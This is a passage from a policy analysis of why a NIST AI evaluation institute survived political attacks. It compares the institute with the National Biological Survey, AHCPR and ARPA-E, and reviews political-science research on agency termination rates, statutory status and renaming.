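The institute's supporters in Congress also separated testing from publication. Sixteen days after the *Journal*'s report, the House Science Committee unanimously approved its bill on the institute, which left publication to the director's discretion. None of the amendments the committee adopted that day changed this.

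## Three other young research bodies under attack

Several explanations fit the institute's survival, and we can't tell them apart from one case, so this section compares it with three older research agencies. Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt set up the National Biological Survey by his own order in 1993. Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research by statute in 1989 and authorized ARPA-E, an energy research agency, in 2007. All three came under attack within about ten years of their founding, and none of them could regulate anyone. But they had different kinds of supporters, so the answers to the five questions about an agency's support differ in each case: how broad it is, how intense it is, whether the supporters can hurt an attacker, whether they share the agency's mission, and whether they reach the person who decides.

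### The National Biological Survey

Babbitt wanted the Interior Department's biologists in one agency, separate from the officials who made and enforced rules about wildlife and land. He took research staff from seven bureaus, mostly from the Fish and Wildlife Service, and the survey opened in November 1993. The Congressional Research Service (1994) put the survey's first budget at about $167 million. By April 1995 the survey had 1,950 employees, according to *Ideology--Science Collision* (1995), a Los Angeles Times editorial that defended it. Its staff tracked migrating birds, studied fish diseases and investigated unexplained deaths of bald eagles.

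Leshy, the department's chief lawyer, thought that Babbitt needed no new law to create the survey. In *Secretary's Authority for Creating the National Biological Survey*, he explained that a 1950 reorganisation plan had transferred almost all the functions of Interior's bureaus to the secretary, who could assign them to whichever office he liked. Babbitt had moved research duties from seven bureaus to a new one. He could not move the National Wetlands Inventory, because a later statute required the Fish and Wildlife Service to carry it out.

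Leshy's list of precedents also shows how little protection such an order gives. One secretary created the Heritage Conservation and Recreation Service in January 1978, and another abolished it in February 1981, a month after President Reagan took office. A similar plan from 1950 covers the Commerce Department, so the institute's legal position is much like the survey's.

The Clinton administration did not ask Congress to authorize the survey, but House Democrats wrote a bill to do so, and the administration strongly supported it (Clinton 1993, *Statement of Administration Policy*). The version the House passed would have required a director with expertise in biology and given the Senate a vote on the appointment.

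Property-rights advocates fought the bill because they feared that if government biologists found a rare species on someone's land, another agency would restrict what the owner could do there. Supporters answered, correctly, that the survey would only collect data, but this didn't fully answer the objection, since regulators could use the data. Thirty years later, Ted Cruz raised much the same objection to NIST's voluntary AI standards.

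Billy Tauzin, then a Louisiana Democrat, led the opposition. The League of Conservation Voters' *National Biological Survey and "Takings"* (1993), an environmental group's account of the votes, reports that he wanted the government to pay owners if its use of the survey's information reduced the value of their land. House leaders kept that amendment off the floor. The House voted 217 to 212 for his amendment to stop the survey from using volunteers, after some of his allies warned of an "eco-gestapo". The Los Angeles Times' *Nationwide Biological Survey* quoted Jack Fields, a Texas Republican, telling the bill's supporters that voters would remember who let "Big Brother" peer over their fences. By then Tauzin supported the bill because it required landowners' consent.

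The House passed the bill 255 to 165 in October 1993, but ProPublica's record of the bill, *H.R.1845*, shows that it got no further than a Senate subcommittee. The House vote split largely along party lines. According to ProPublica's *House Vote 530*, Democrats voted 213 to 35 for the bill and Republicans 130 to 41 against it.

Congress funded the survey anyway, on the condition that staff get an owner's written permission before any new survey on private land. In June 1994 Wayne Allard, a Colorado Republican, tried to remove the survey's entire budget but lost, with 169 votes for and more than 250 against, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *A New Biological Survey* (1994). The survey had money and a friendly majority in the House but no law establishing it, which is roughly where the institute stood in the autumn of 2024.

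Republicans won both chambers that November. The survey was on a list of possible savings that accompanied the Contract with America, the House Republicans' election manifesto, and leading members said they would provide no money for programmes that Congress had not authorized. On January 5, 1995, the day after the new Congress met, the survey became the National Biological Service. According to Friend's *Conservation Landmarks*, the official reason was that the new name described the agency's mission more accurately. The change also removed the word "survey", which alarmed landowners, but the opposition did not ease.

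### The part of the survey with a law of its own

The survey's supporters had begun to organise before the new Congress met. In December 1994 Ruf, who chaired the wildlife ecology department at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, sent colleagues a packet of appeals from wildlife groups and asked them to contact their members of Congress as soon as possible (Ruf 1994). The president of an association of university wildlife programmes sent a similar request, telling members that Ron Pulliam, the survey's director, had asked them to help protect "the science capability of our disciplines". The survey was calling on its supporters much as the Army Corps of Engineers had done in 1977, though it had far less warning.

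Much of the campaign was really about the Cooperative Research Units, small groups of federal scientists who work at universities with state wildlife agencies. Babbitt had moved them into the survey in 1993. They were about sixty years old, operated in 37 states and had their own statute. In the early 1980s, the president's budget left them out for more than three years, and their partners lobbied until Congress restored them.

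Ruf suggested telling legislators that the units did "research rather than surveys" and that Congress had authorized them. This defended the units well but implicitly conceded two of the main complaints against the agency that housed them. The industry groups that wrote to Howard Lutnick in March 2025 did something similar when they praised NIST and left out the institute. Both times, supporters defended the oldest and best-liked body, which was part of the threatened agency in 1994 but the institute's parent in 2025.

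The two chambers disagreed about where to put the survey's scientists. Senators wanted to move them to a new Natural Resources Science Agency. Ralph Regula, the Ohio Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Interior's budget, told the House in July 1995 that he preferred a science arm within the US Geological Survey (USGS), according to the Congressional Record. President Clinton vetoed the first bill that contained Regula's plan. *Appropriations for FY1996* (Greenwood, 1996) lists the administration's objections about Indian programmes, logging in Alaska and endangered species, but none about the loss of the survey. Clinton signed a later version of the bill in April 1996.

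That law gave the USGS $137 million for the survey's research, about $25 million less than the survey had received the year before. Negotiators told the USGS to take most of the cuts from administration and headquarters to preserve its scientific capacity. They also kept the rule on private land and extended it to aerial surveys that could be used to designate habitat for endangered species. Volunteers could take part only if they had proper training and someone verified their data.

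The merger took effect in October 1996, when the service became the USGS's Biological Resources Division, according to EBSCO's *National Biological Service*. The LTER Network, a group of ecological research sites, published an announcement that work would continue at 16 science centres and at the campus units. It also reported that the administration's 1997 budget proposed to expand the units. Congress later rejected another proposal to eliminate them, made by President Trump for fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS)* (2020).

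The survey had fairly broad support, since most of the country had wildlife scientists and state agencies, but that support was intense mainly among people who had worked with the units for decades. Few people outside the department had reason to feel that strongly about a one-year-old organisation, and its staff had only recently left the bureaus whose managers used their research. The scientists also had little leverage over western Republicans, who worried more about angry landowners at election time. But the scientists could reach the appropriators. They wanted research more than a particular agency, and Regula's plan gave them most of that research.

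It is less clear that a statute would have saved the survey. Greenwood reports that critics called it "statutorily unauthorized", although some 21 laws covered its separate functions. The lack of a single law gave opponents a respectable argument that was complicated to answer. But a statute gives little protection against a hostile congressional majority, which can pass another law to override it. The same 1996 act closed the Bureau of Mines, which Congress had established in 1910. The House committee justified that closure partly by citing what it saw as the administration's weakening support for the bureau.

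The survey benefited from joining an old agency that had its own admirers. The USGS, founded in 1879, had also been on the Contract with America's list, but it kept its basic programmes at about their 1995 level. NIST's reputation may have protected the institute in the same way in 2025. The institute was already part of NIST when the trouble began, though, while the survey had to give up its separate existence to get similar protection.

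### The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 with little opposition, according to *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (Gray, Gusmano and Collins, 2003). Its researchers studied which treatments worked in ordinary medical practice, what they cost and who could get them. Its mission statement listed "outcomes, quality, cost, and utilization" along with access to care. The law that created the agency also required it to arrange for panels of experts to write guidelines for doctors and patients.

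One panel, chaired by the orthopaedic surgeon Stanley Bigos, published its guideline on acute low back pain in December 1994. Its 23 members, who came from several professions, concluded that most patients get better within about a month with simple care and that surgery helps only a few. Separately, an agency-funded research team had reviewed studies of spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae together, and found little good evidence that it worked better than the alternatives.

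Doctors were free to ignore the guideline, but insurers could use it to refuse payment, so surgeons who performed many back operations could lose a good deal of income. The North American Spine Society criticised the research team's methods, and a surgeon on the society's board founded the Center for Patient Advocacy, which lobbied Congress to end the agency's funding. A manufacturer of screws used in fusion operations sued to stop publication of the guideline. Richard Deyo, who led the research team, and several colleagues described these events in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. His team was one of the surgeons' targets, so the account is not neutral, but the lobbying was public.

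In 1995 House Republicans tried to end the agency's funding. They were looking for agencies to close and associated this one with President Clinton's failed health plan, so they probably did not need the surgeons to give them the idea. The surgeons gave them a medical case for closing it and some motivated constituents. The agency's defenders included the Association for Health Services Research, whose members relied on its grants, and the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine. The agency also had some Republican supporters, particularly in the Senate. Gray and colleagues write that it "narrowly escaped being eliminated".

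Congress cut the agency's budget to about $125 million for fiscal 1996, roughly a fifth less than the year before. The agency then stopped producing guidelines, after publishing 19. Instead it paid research centres to review the evidence on particular treatments, and left medical societies, insurers and others to turn the reviews into advice for doctors.

The agency gave up this work although a statute still required it to arrange for guidelines. Its leaders seem to have decided that the guidelines put the rest of the agency in too much danger, and the supporters who had just saved it did not make them continue. Most of these supporters wanted research money, and medical societies that wrote their own guidelines may have been glad to lose a competitor. This resembles the bargain that Selznick found in the Tennessee Valley, except that this agency conceded to its enemies.

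In December 1999 Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Gray and colleagues describe "overwhelming support" for the change, which came only four years after the agency had nearly closed. The new name dropped the word "policy", and the new law barred the agency from mandating national standards of medical practice. AHRQ (2000) described its new mission as improving the "quality, appropriateness, and effectiveness" of health services. The language changed more than the research did, because the agency continued to study costs. Costs still came first in the title of the main research line in its fiscal 2003 budget request to Congress.

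The renamed agency, AHRQ, reported a budget of $298.7 million in fiscal 2002, more than twice what it had received in 1996. The George W. Bush administration proposed cutting $48.7 million the next year, but Congress kept the budget at about $300 million. By then the agency was also courting the people who used its work. AHRQ's *Agency News and Notes* summarises a 2003 article in which the agency's director, Carolyn Clancy, described closer ties with professional associations, foundations and the agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people.

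Far more people stood to gain from the back-pain guideline than to lose from it. But surgeons who lose an operation know which agency was responsible, and patients who are spared an unnecessary one seldom do. The agency's researchers and its friends in medicine had enough influence in Congress to keep it open, and their grants gave them a strong reason to try, but they had less reason to fight for the guidelines. Gray and colleagues ask why a government that spends "vast sums on basic biomedical research" is so reluctant to pay for research on health services. Part of the reason may be that patients and their families hope for a cure and will campaign for it, while a finding that a popular treatment does little good mostly creates opponents.

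The institute had not yet made enemies of this kind by late 2026. It had published few evaluations of American models, and no developer is known to have lost many customers because of one. If large buyers began to reject models that tested badly, a developer might respond as the spine surgeons did. The institute's lack of regulatory power would not prevent this, since the health agency had none either.

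The 1999 statute did not permanently end the agency's troubles. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would merge the agency with another office to form an Office of Strategy.

### ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) pays for energy research that is too risky for most companies. Congress modelled it on the Pentagon's DARPA. The Congressional Research Service's *ARPA-E and the FY2016 Budget Request* quotes the 2007 statute, which gave the agency the job of overcoming "long-term and high-risk technological barriers". ARPA-E received its first money in fiscal 2009 and had supported more than 400 projects by the time of the report.

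ARPA-E's authorizations for specific amounts of money expired in fiscal 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). The agency survived because the section that established it had no expiration date and Congress kept funding it. One House bill would have authorized only $140 million a year for 2016 and 2017, but appropriators gave ARPA-E $306 million for 2017, so the bill's low figure did the agency little harm. By contrast, some of the bills on the institute would end the office itself after a few years unless Congress acted again.

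President Trump proposed to eliminate ARPA-E in his first full budget, in May 2017, and in each of the next three.

| Fiscal year | What the administration proposed | What Congress provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | No new projects, and closure by mid-2019 | About $353 million |
| 2019 | Elimination | $366 million |
| 2020 | Elimination, with closure in fiscal 2022 | $425 million |
| 2021 | Elimination, with other energy offices adopting its methods | $427 million |

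ARPA-E's planned closing date moved from 2019 to 2022, while its budget grew by about 40 percent between 2017 and 2021. The Energy Act of 2020 also widened its mission to include nuclear waste cleanup and the reliability and security of energy systems, the American Institute of Physics reported.

Congress was divided over the agency at first. House appropriators went along with the proposed closure in 2017 but changed their minds the next year. In 2018 Paul Gosar, an Arizona Republican, offered an amendment to remove ARPA-E's funding. Mike Simpson of Idaho, the Republican in charge of the House energy spending bill, spoke in "strong opposition" and cited the agency's successes. AIP credited the agency's improved prospects to the House appropriators' reversal, new bipartisan support on the House Science Committee and the Senate's consistent support. Lamar Alexander, the Tennessee Republican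 who chaired the Senate's energy spending subcommittee, was one of the agency's firmest supporters.

The agency also had influential supporters in business before it opened. Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, chaired the National Academies committee that proposed it in 2005. In 2010, a group of business leaders including Augustine and Bill Gates asked for $1 billion a year for it. Universities had a more direct interest because their researchers won many of its grants, and start-ups won others. ITIF (2021), a think tank that promotes technology policy, was still recommending ways to increase the agency's contribution after the last of Trump's proposals had failed.

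ARPA-E had few organised opponents. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted it closed and such investments left to the market. But no industry is known to have campaigned against ARPA-E as the spine surgeons had against the health agency. An energy company that disliked one ARPA-E project could often find another that might help it.

ARPA-E's director could not join the public defence. In March 2020 he appeared before the House subcommittee that funded the agency and presented the proposal to eliminate it. Genatowski (2020), in *Statement of the Director of ARPA-E, Lane Genatowski*, said that the department's applied energy offices would adopt ARPA-E's approach to developing technology. A director works for the president, so outside supporters have to speak for an agency when the president wants to close it. The institute's heads have been in the same position.

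### The money that the Energy Department held back

The Energy Department began to act on the first closure plan before Congress had voted on it. In 2017 ARPA-E had $91 million not yet committed to projects. In his budget, the president asked Congress to cancel about $46 million and let the agency spend the other $45 million on closing down. The department told ARPA-E to hold the full $91 million in the meantime.

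Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to look into ARPA-E's funds, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *GAO Finds Trump Administration Illegally withheld ARPA-E Funds* (2017). GAO audits the executive branch for Congress. Its staff contacted ARPA-E in September, and officials there confirmed that they were withholding the money on the department's instructions.

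Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel money that Congress has provided must send Congress a special message. The government may then hold the money for 45 days of congressional session, but must release it if Congress has not approved the cancellation by then. A proposal in the yearly budget does not count as a special message. GAO's *Impoundment of the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Appropriation Resulting from Legislative Proposals* (2017) therefore concluded in December that withholding ARPA-E's money had been illegal. By then the department's lawyers had intervened and ARPA-E could spend the money again.

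The department also slowed the agency in a way that did not break this law. Between May and September 2017, it reviewed ARPA-E's planned funding and delayed new awards until it had finished. GAO found that the department approved nearly all of the funding and did not have to report the delay to Congress. For researchers waiting to hire staff, the legal delay might have been about as disruptive as an illegal one. In its 2020 spending law, Congress told the department to spend its energy research money promptly, according to AIP.

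Johnson's inquiry worked because ARPA-E had its own appropriation, so GAO could compare what Congress had given the agency with what the agency was free to spend. The institute has no separate appropriation. If a commerce secretary spent the institute's share of NIST's money elsewhere in NIST's AI programme, no money would go unspent, and GAO would probably have nothing to report under the 1974 act.

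On the five questions, ARPA-E did better than either of the other agencies. Its supporters came from business and universities in many states. They cared because they received or hoped for its grants, and they wanted it to do what Congress had created it to do. They could not do much to punish a president, but they didn't need to, because the president could not close ARPA-E without Congress, and the senators who wrote its budget supported it.

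### Comparing the three

Who attacks a research body seems to matter as much as its statute. Congressional majorities attacked the survey and the health agency, and both disputes ended in compromises among legislators. A president attacked ARPA-E, but its statute and separate budget meant he needed Congress's help, and Congress refused. The institute also faced an administration, but Lutnick could rewrite its mission without asking anyone. On this evidence, codifying the institute would help it most against a future president or secretary, and least against a hostile Congress.

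Funding also helped these bodies gain defenders. ARPA-E and the health agency gave grants to outside researchers, and the Cooperative Research Units placed federal scientists on university campuses. Professors whose grants are threatened will usually write to their senators without much prompting. The institute spends most of its money on its own staff, so the companies it works with would not lose grants if it were cut.

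The table covers the years of each attack and its immediate aftermath.

| | National Biological Survey | Agency for Health Care Policy and Research | ARPA-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | None of its own | Yes, from 1989 | Yes, from 2007 |
| Main supporters | Wildlife scientists, universities, conservation groups | Health researchers, some medical groups | Business leaders, universities, appropriators of both parties |
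| Organised opponents | Property-rights advocates | Spine surgeons | Few, mainly conservative think tanks |
| Existence | Absorbed into the USGS in 1996 | Kept, with a new name in 1999 | Kept |
| Budget | Cut to $137 million after the merger | Cut by about a fifth, then more than doubled by 2002 | Rose from $306 million to $427 million |
| Mission | Research continued, with limits on private land | Guidelines ended, research continued | Kept and later widened |

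These cases illustrate a pattern but cannot prove it. They were chosen because they differed in legal footing and support, but they also differed in many other ways, including their fields and the Congresses they faced. ARPA-E had both a statute and the strongest supporters, so its success does not show which mattered more. Even the smallest of these agencies had more than ten times the institute's budget.

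Other cases could have given a different impression. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, was established by statute and admired by many scientists. Congress stopped funding it in 1995 but never repealed the statute, so the office still legally exists, without any staff.

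## What studies of many agencies show

Political scientists have also compiled the histories of hundreds of federal agencies and looked for what the short-lived ones had in common. More than half of the agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the end of 1997. Agencies were more likely to end if they had no statute and faced a president from a different party, as the institute did in 2025. But these researchers mostly counted endings, and very few measured outside support.

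### The chance of ending in a given year

Researchers measure an agency's risk by its hazard rate, the chance that it will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. This lets them include agencies that still exist, whose final age nobody knows.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory, to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended, which is 59 percent, although the article prints 62. Lewis recorded each agency once for every year it existed, for a total of 6,550 records, so an agency's average chance of ending in a given year was about 3.8 percent (251 divided by 6,550).

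An agency with a hazard of 3.8 percent a year has a 96.2 percent chance of surviving any one year. Its chance of surviving five years is 0.962 to the fifth power, or about 82 percent. The hazard can also change from year to year. If it were 3.8 percent for two years and then 12 percent for three, the chance of surviving all five would be 0.962² × 0.88³, or about 63 percent. So an agency can face a high risk for several years and still be more likely than not to survive.

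Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, compared eleven studies from several countries and estimated that, on average, about 1.5 percent of agencies ended each year. This figure understates the yearly risk of an agency ending, because they divided the share of agencies that ended by the length of each study, and many agencies did not exist for the whole period.

### Why Kaufman found so few deaths

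Herbert Kaufman began this line of research with *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which compared the federal bodies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. About 15 percent of the 1923 group had disappeared, according to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010). That is about 0.3 percent a year, less than a tenth of the average annual rate in Lewis's data.

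Much of the gap comes from the choice of agencies. Lewis pointed out that Kaufman's comparison missed every body that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973. Boin and colleagues traced 63 bodies created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that just over half lasted no more than 12 years, so Kaufman could not have counted those. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, and many of his agencies performed core functions of government. He admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

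Kaufman and Lewis also defined an ending differently. Lewis sometimes counted an agency as terminated when its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere under another name. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the example of the Council on Economic Policy, created in 1973, which the Economic Policy Board absorbed a year later. We should therefore expect the government's activities to end less often than Lewis found that agencies did. But Kaufman's figure greatly understates the risk to a young office that wants to remain separate.

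### Agencies without a statute

Kaufman found that agencies created by statute survived no better than others. Lewis used a broader sample and found that statutory agencies were about half as likely to end in any given year as those created by executive action.

Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, examined 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995. Agencies created by law had lasted 17.6 years on average, those created by departmental order 12.1 years, and those created by executive order 8.8 years. These averages include agencies that were still running when the data ended, so they understate full lifetimes. The institute, which the Commerce Department set up, is in the same category as the 172 agencies created by departmental order.

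Other researchers disagree about how much a statute helps. Kuipers and colleagues list six studies that tested whether having one improves an agency's survival. Three found that it does, and three found no clear effect. Among the New Deal bodies, those with a statute lasted 37 years on average, while those created by executive or departmental order lasted less than nine. But only eight were created by such an order, and Boin and colleagues found no significant effect of legal origin once they allowed for other differences between the bodies.

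A statute may also partly reflect support that an agency already had. Howell and Lewis argue that presidents often create agencies with enough supporters in Congress to get funding but too few to pass a law. That describes the institute in 2024. Spending bills usually need only a simple majority, and Congress can't fight over every item in them. By the time it votes, the new agency may also have staff and admirers. President Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order, and it had 600 volunteers in eight countries before Congress moved to give it a statute.

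If agencies with statutes also tend to start with more supporters, that support must be part of why they last longer. Codifying the institute might therefore reduce its risk of being abolished by less than the half that Lewis's figures suggest.

How an agency was created also affects how easily a president can control it. Howell and Lewis found that 31 percent of agencies created by law had leaders with fixed terms, compared with none of the 215 created by executive or departmental order. The law limited who could be appointed in 41 percent of agencies created by law, but in only 2 percent of those created by departmental order. The institute's quick succession of directors in 2026 would have been harder to arrange at many agencies designed by Congress.

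Congress often deliberately insulates agencies from the White House. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, warned that if those agencies also last longest, presidents could lose the ability to manage the executive branch. So the independence that an agency's supporters value can weaken democratic control.

### When the other party takes over

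According to Lewis, an agency's risk of being closed was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because the agency's defenders then had fewer places from which to block its closure. Agencies of all kinds were also at greater risk under Republican presidents.

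All three conditions applied to the institute in January 2025. Lewis's combined estimates imply that moving from a Democratic president and a divided Congress to full Republican control would multiply a body's yearly risk by roughly four or five. The institute avoided the most dangerous combination in the data, in which control of the House has also changed, because Republicans already held the House when the Commerce Department created it in 2023.

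Even if the institute's hazard had risen to 12 percent a year, it would have had a 77 percent chance of lasting through 2025 and 2026. The 12 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has estimated the institute's own risk. But at that rate, an agency with ordinary support could well have survived these two years, so the institute's survival is weak evidence that its supporters were unusually effective.

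Two other studies link the ending of programmes and agencies to political change. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed federal programmes, which are usually narrower than agencies. They argue that a Congress is most likely to transform, cut or end programmes it inherited from a Congress with a very different balance of parties. In Britain, James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers set themselves apart from their predecessors by closing agencies those predecessors had created. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close. Howard Lutnick's decision to rename an office that Gina Raimondo had announced fits this pattern, though he did not close it.

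The evidence on hostile governments is more mixed than Lewis's results suggest. In the comparison by Kuipers and colleagues, five of eight studies found that agencies were more likely to end after political turnover. Only one of five found a clear effect from having a government whose politics differed from those of the agency's creator. Friendly governments can also close agencies. A Democratic president and Congress abolished 83 percent of the New Deal bodies that ended, often after the emergency that had justified them was over.

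### How risk changes with age

In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) tested the older theory that agencies are most vulnerable at birth and grow safer every year as their ties to the groups they serve strengthen. They used 398 agencies from Lewis's list, after removing temporary bodies and correcting some entries. They instead expected the risk of closure to start low, rise and then fall. In their model, politicians learn whether an agency is any good mainly from rare events such as scandals and visible failures. Because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, politicians wait for more evidence before acting.

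The data broadly fit, with risk rising during the early years and declining later, though the paper's abstract puts the peak at five years and its conclusion puts it at 12. The least restrictive model gives only marginal evidence that the first year is safer than the fifth. The later decline is clearer, but it doesn't prove that agencies gain supporters as they age, because if the weakest agencies close first, the survivors will look safer even when no agency has become stronger.

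Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to end when the government ran a large deficit. Closing an agency saves less than people expect, because the government often has to continue the agency's work, pay departing staff and compensate people who would otherwise object. A later British study found the opposite, so this result may not apply everywhere.

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik gave figures for the programmes that Berry and colleagues studied. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing substantially or ending, but only about a 1 percent chance of ending outright. The institute turned three in November 2026, so its riskiest years may still be ahead on either estimate of when the risk peaks.

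### Supporters are mostly missing from the data

Much of this research is based on the idea that outside supporters keep agencies alive, but neither Lewis's study nor his study with Carpenter measures that support. Carpenter and Lewis write that a measure of each agency's interest-group support would be useful, but that researchers would need to collect it for more than 6,500 agency-years. A single score for each agency would not be enough, because groups change their minds and lose influence.

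The available proxies for industry and congressional support are poor. A change of party may remove an agency's friends from office, but it reveals little about support from companies or charities that lobby whoever is in power. An agency's age might indicate stronger ties to clients, or just that weaker agencies have already disappeared. Lewis used a separate line in the federal budget as a proxy for an agency's size, and it made no clear difference in most of the models.

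Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that interest groups and supportive constituencies usually do more to sustain a policy than its popularity when Congress passes it. He also argued that policies last longer when businesses make investments that depend on them and are hard to reverse. That would help explain why industry defended NIST's risk framework more firmly than it defended the institute. But these are judgments drawn from many policy studies, and they do not provide the missing measure.

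A proper test of whether support protects agencies would need counts of supporters and records of which agencies were ended, for the same set of agencies. Meier had only the counts, and Lewis had only the records of endings.

### Would the renaming count as a death?

Researchers disagree about what counts as the end of a public body. Kuipers and colleagues describe two approaches. Scholars interested in political control record most changes that politicians make to an agency, including a new name, while those interested in institutions treat such changes as adaptation and count an agency as dead only when nothing of it remains. Kuipers and colleagues would record "transitions", which include changes of name, parent organisation and legal status, rather than classify agencies as alive or dead.

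| Study | What counts | June 2025 renaming | Autumn 2026 renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Closure with all functions, or a change of name, location and function together | No | No |
| Carpenter and Lewis | Listing as terminated in the *Manual*, plus changes in name, functions, and personnel and organisation | No | No |
| Boin and colleagues | Abolition, merger or split, but not a new name with some new functions | No | No |
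| Kuipers and colleagues | Any transition, including a new name | Yes, as a transition | Yes, as a transition |

In 2025 the institute changed its name and some of its functions, but it stayed inside NIST and kept most of its technical work. It survived under the three stricter rules, but could count as having ended twice in less than three years under the broadest version of the political-control approach. The institute might not have qualified for Lewis's list, which left out research institutions and offices too small to appear in the *Manual*.

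These rules can also produce odd results. Under Lewis's rule, the institute would count as terminated if a later secretary moved it out of NIST with a new name, new duties and twice the money, but not if it stayed there and stopped publishing its results.

In a study of termination, the researcher records only whether each agency ended in a given year, so a change of mission that leaves the agency in place does not appear in the data. The institute would have the same entry for 2026 as for 2024, despite its new mission. Lewis recognised part of this problem, and wrote that the share of terminated agencies could be higher if it included those whose missions had changed fundamentally.

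Carpenter and Lewis also did not count an agency as ended when politicians had made it ineffective by cutting its budget. They thought such cases were rare and often led to formal closure anyway. By their rule, the mass dismissals planned for NIST in early 2025 would not have counted as ending the institute.

Newer methods solve some of this. *Termination, aggregation, or replacement?* (Yesilkagit 2021) treats the three outcomes in its title as separate risks, so a merger need not count as the same event as a closure. But an agency can keep its structure and start doing different work for different people. Even a list of transitions would record the institute's two renamings in the same way, although the first came with a new mission and the second mainly brought new vocabulary.
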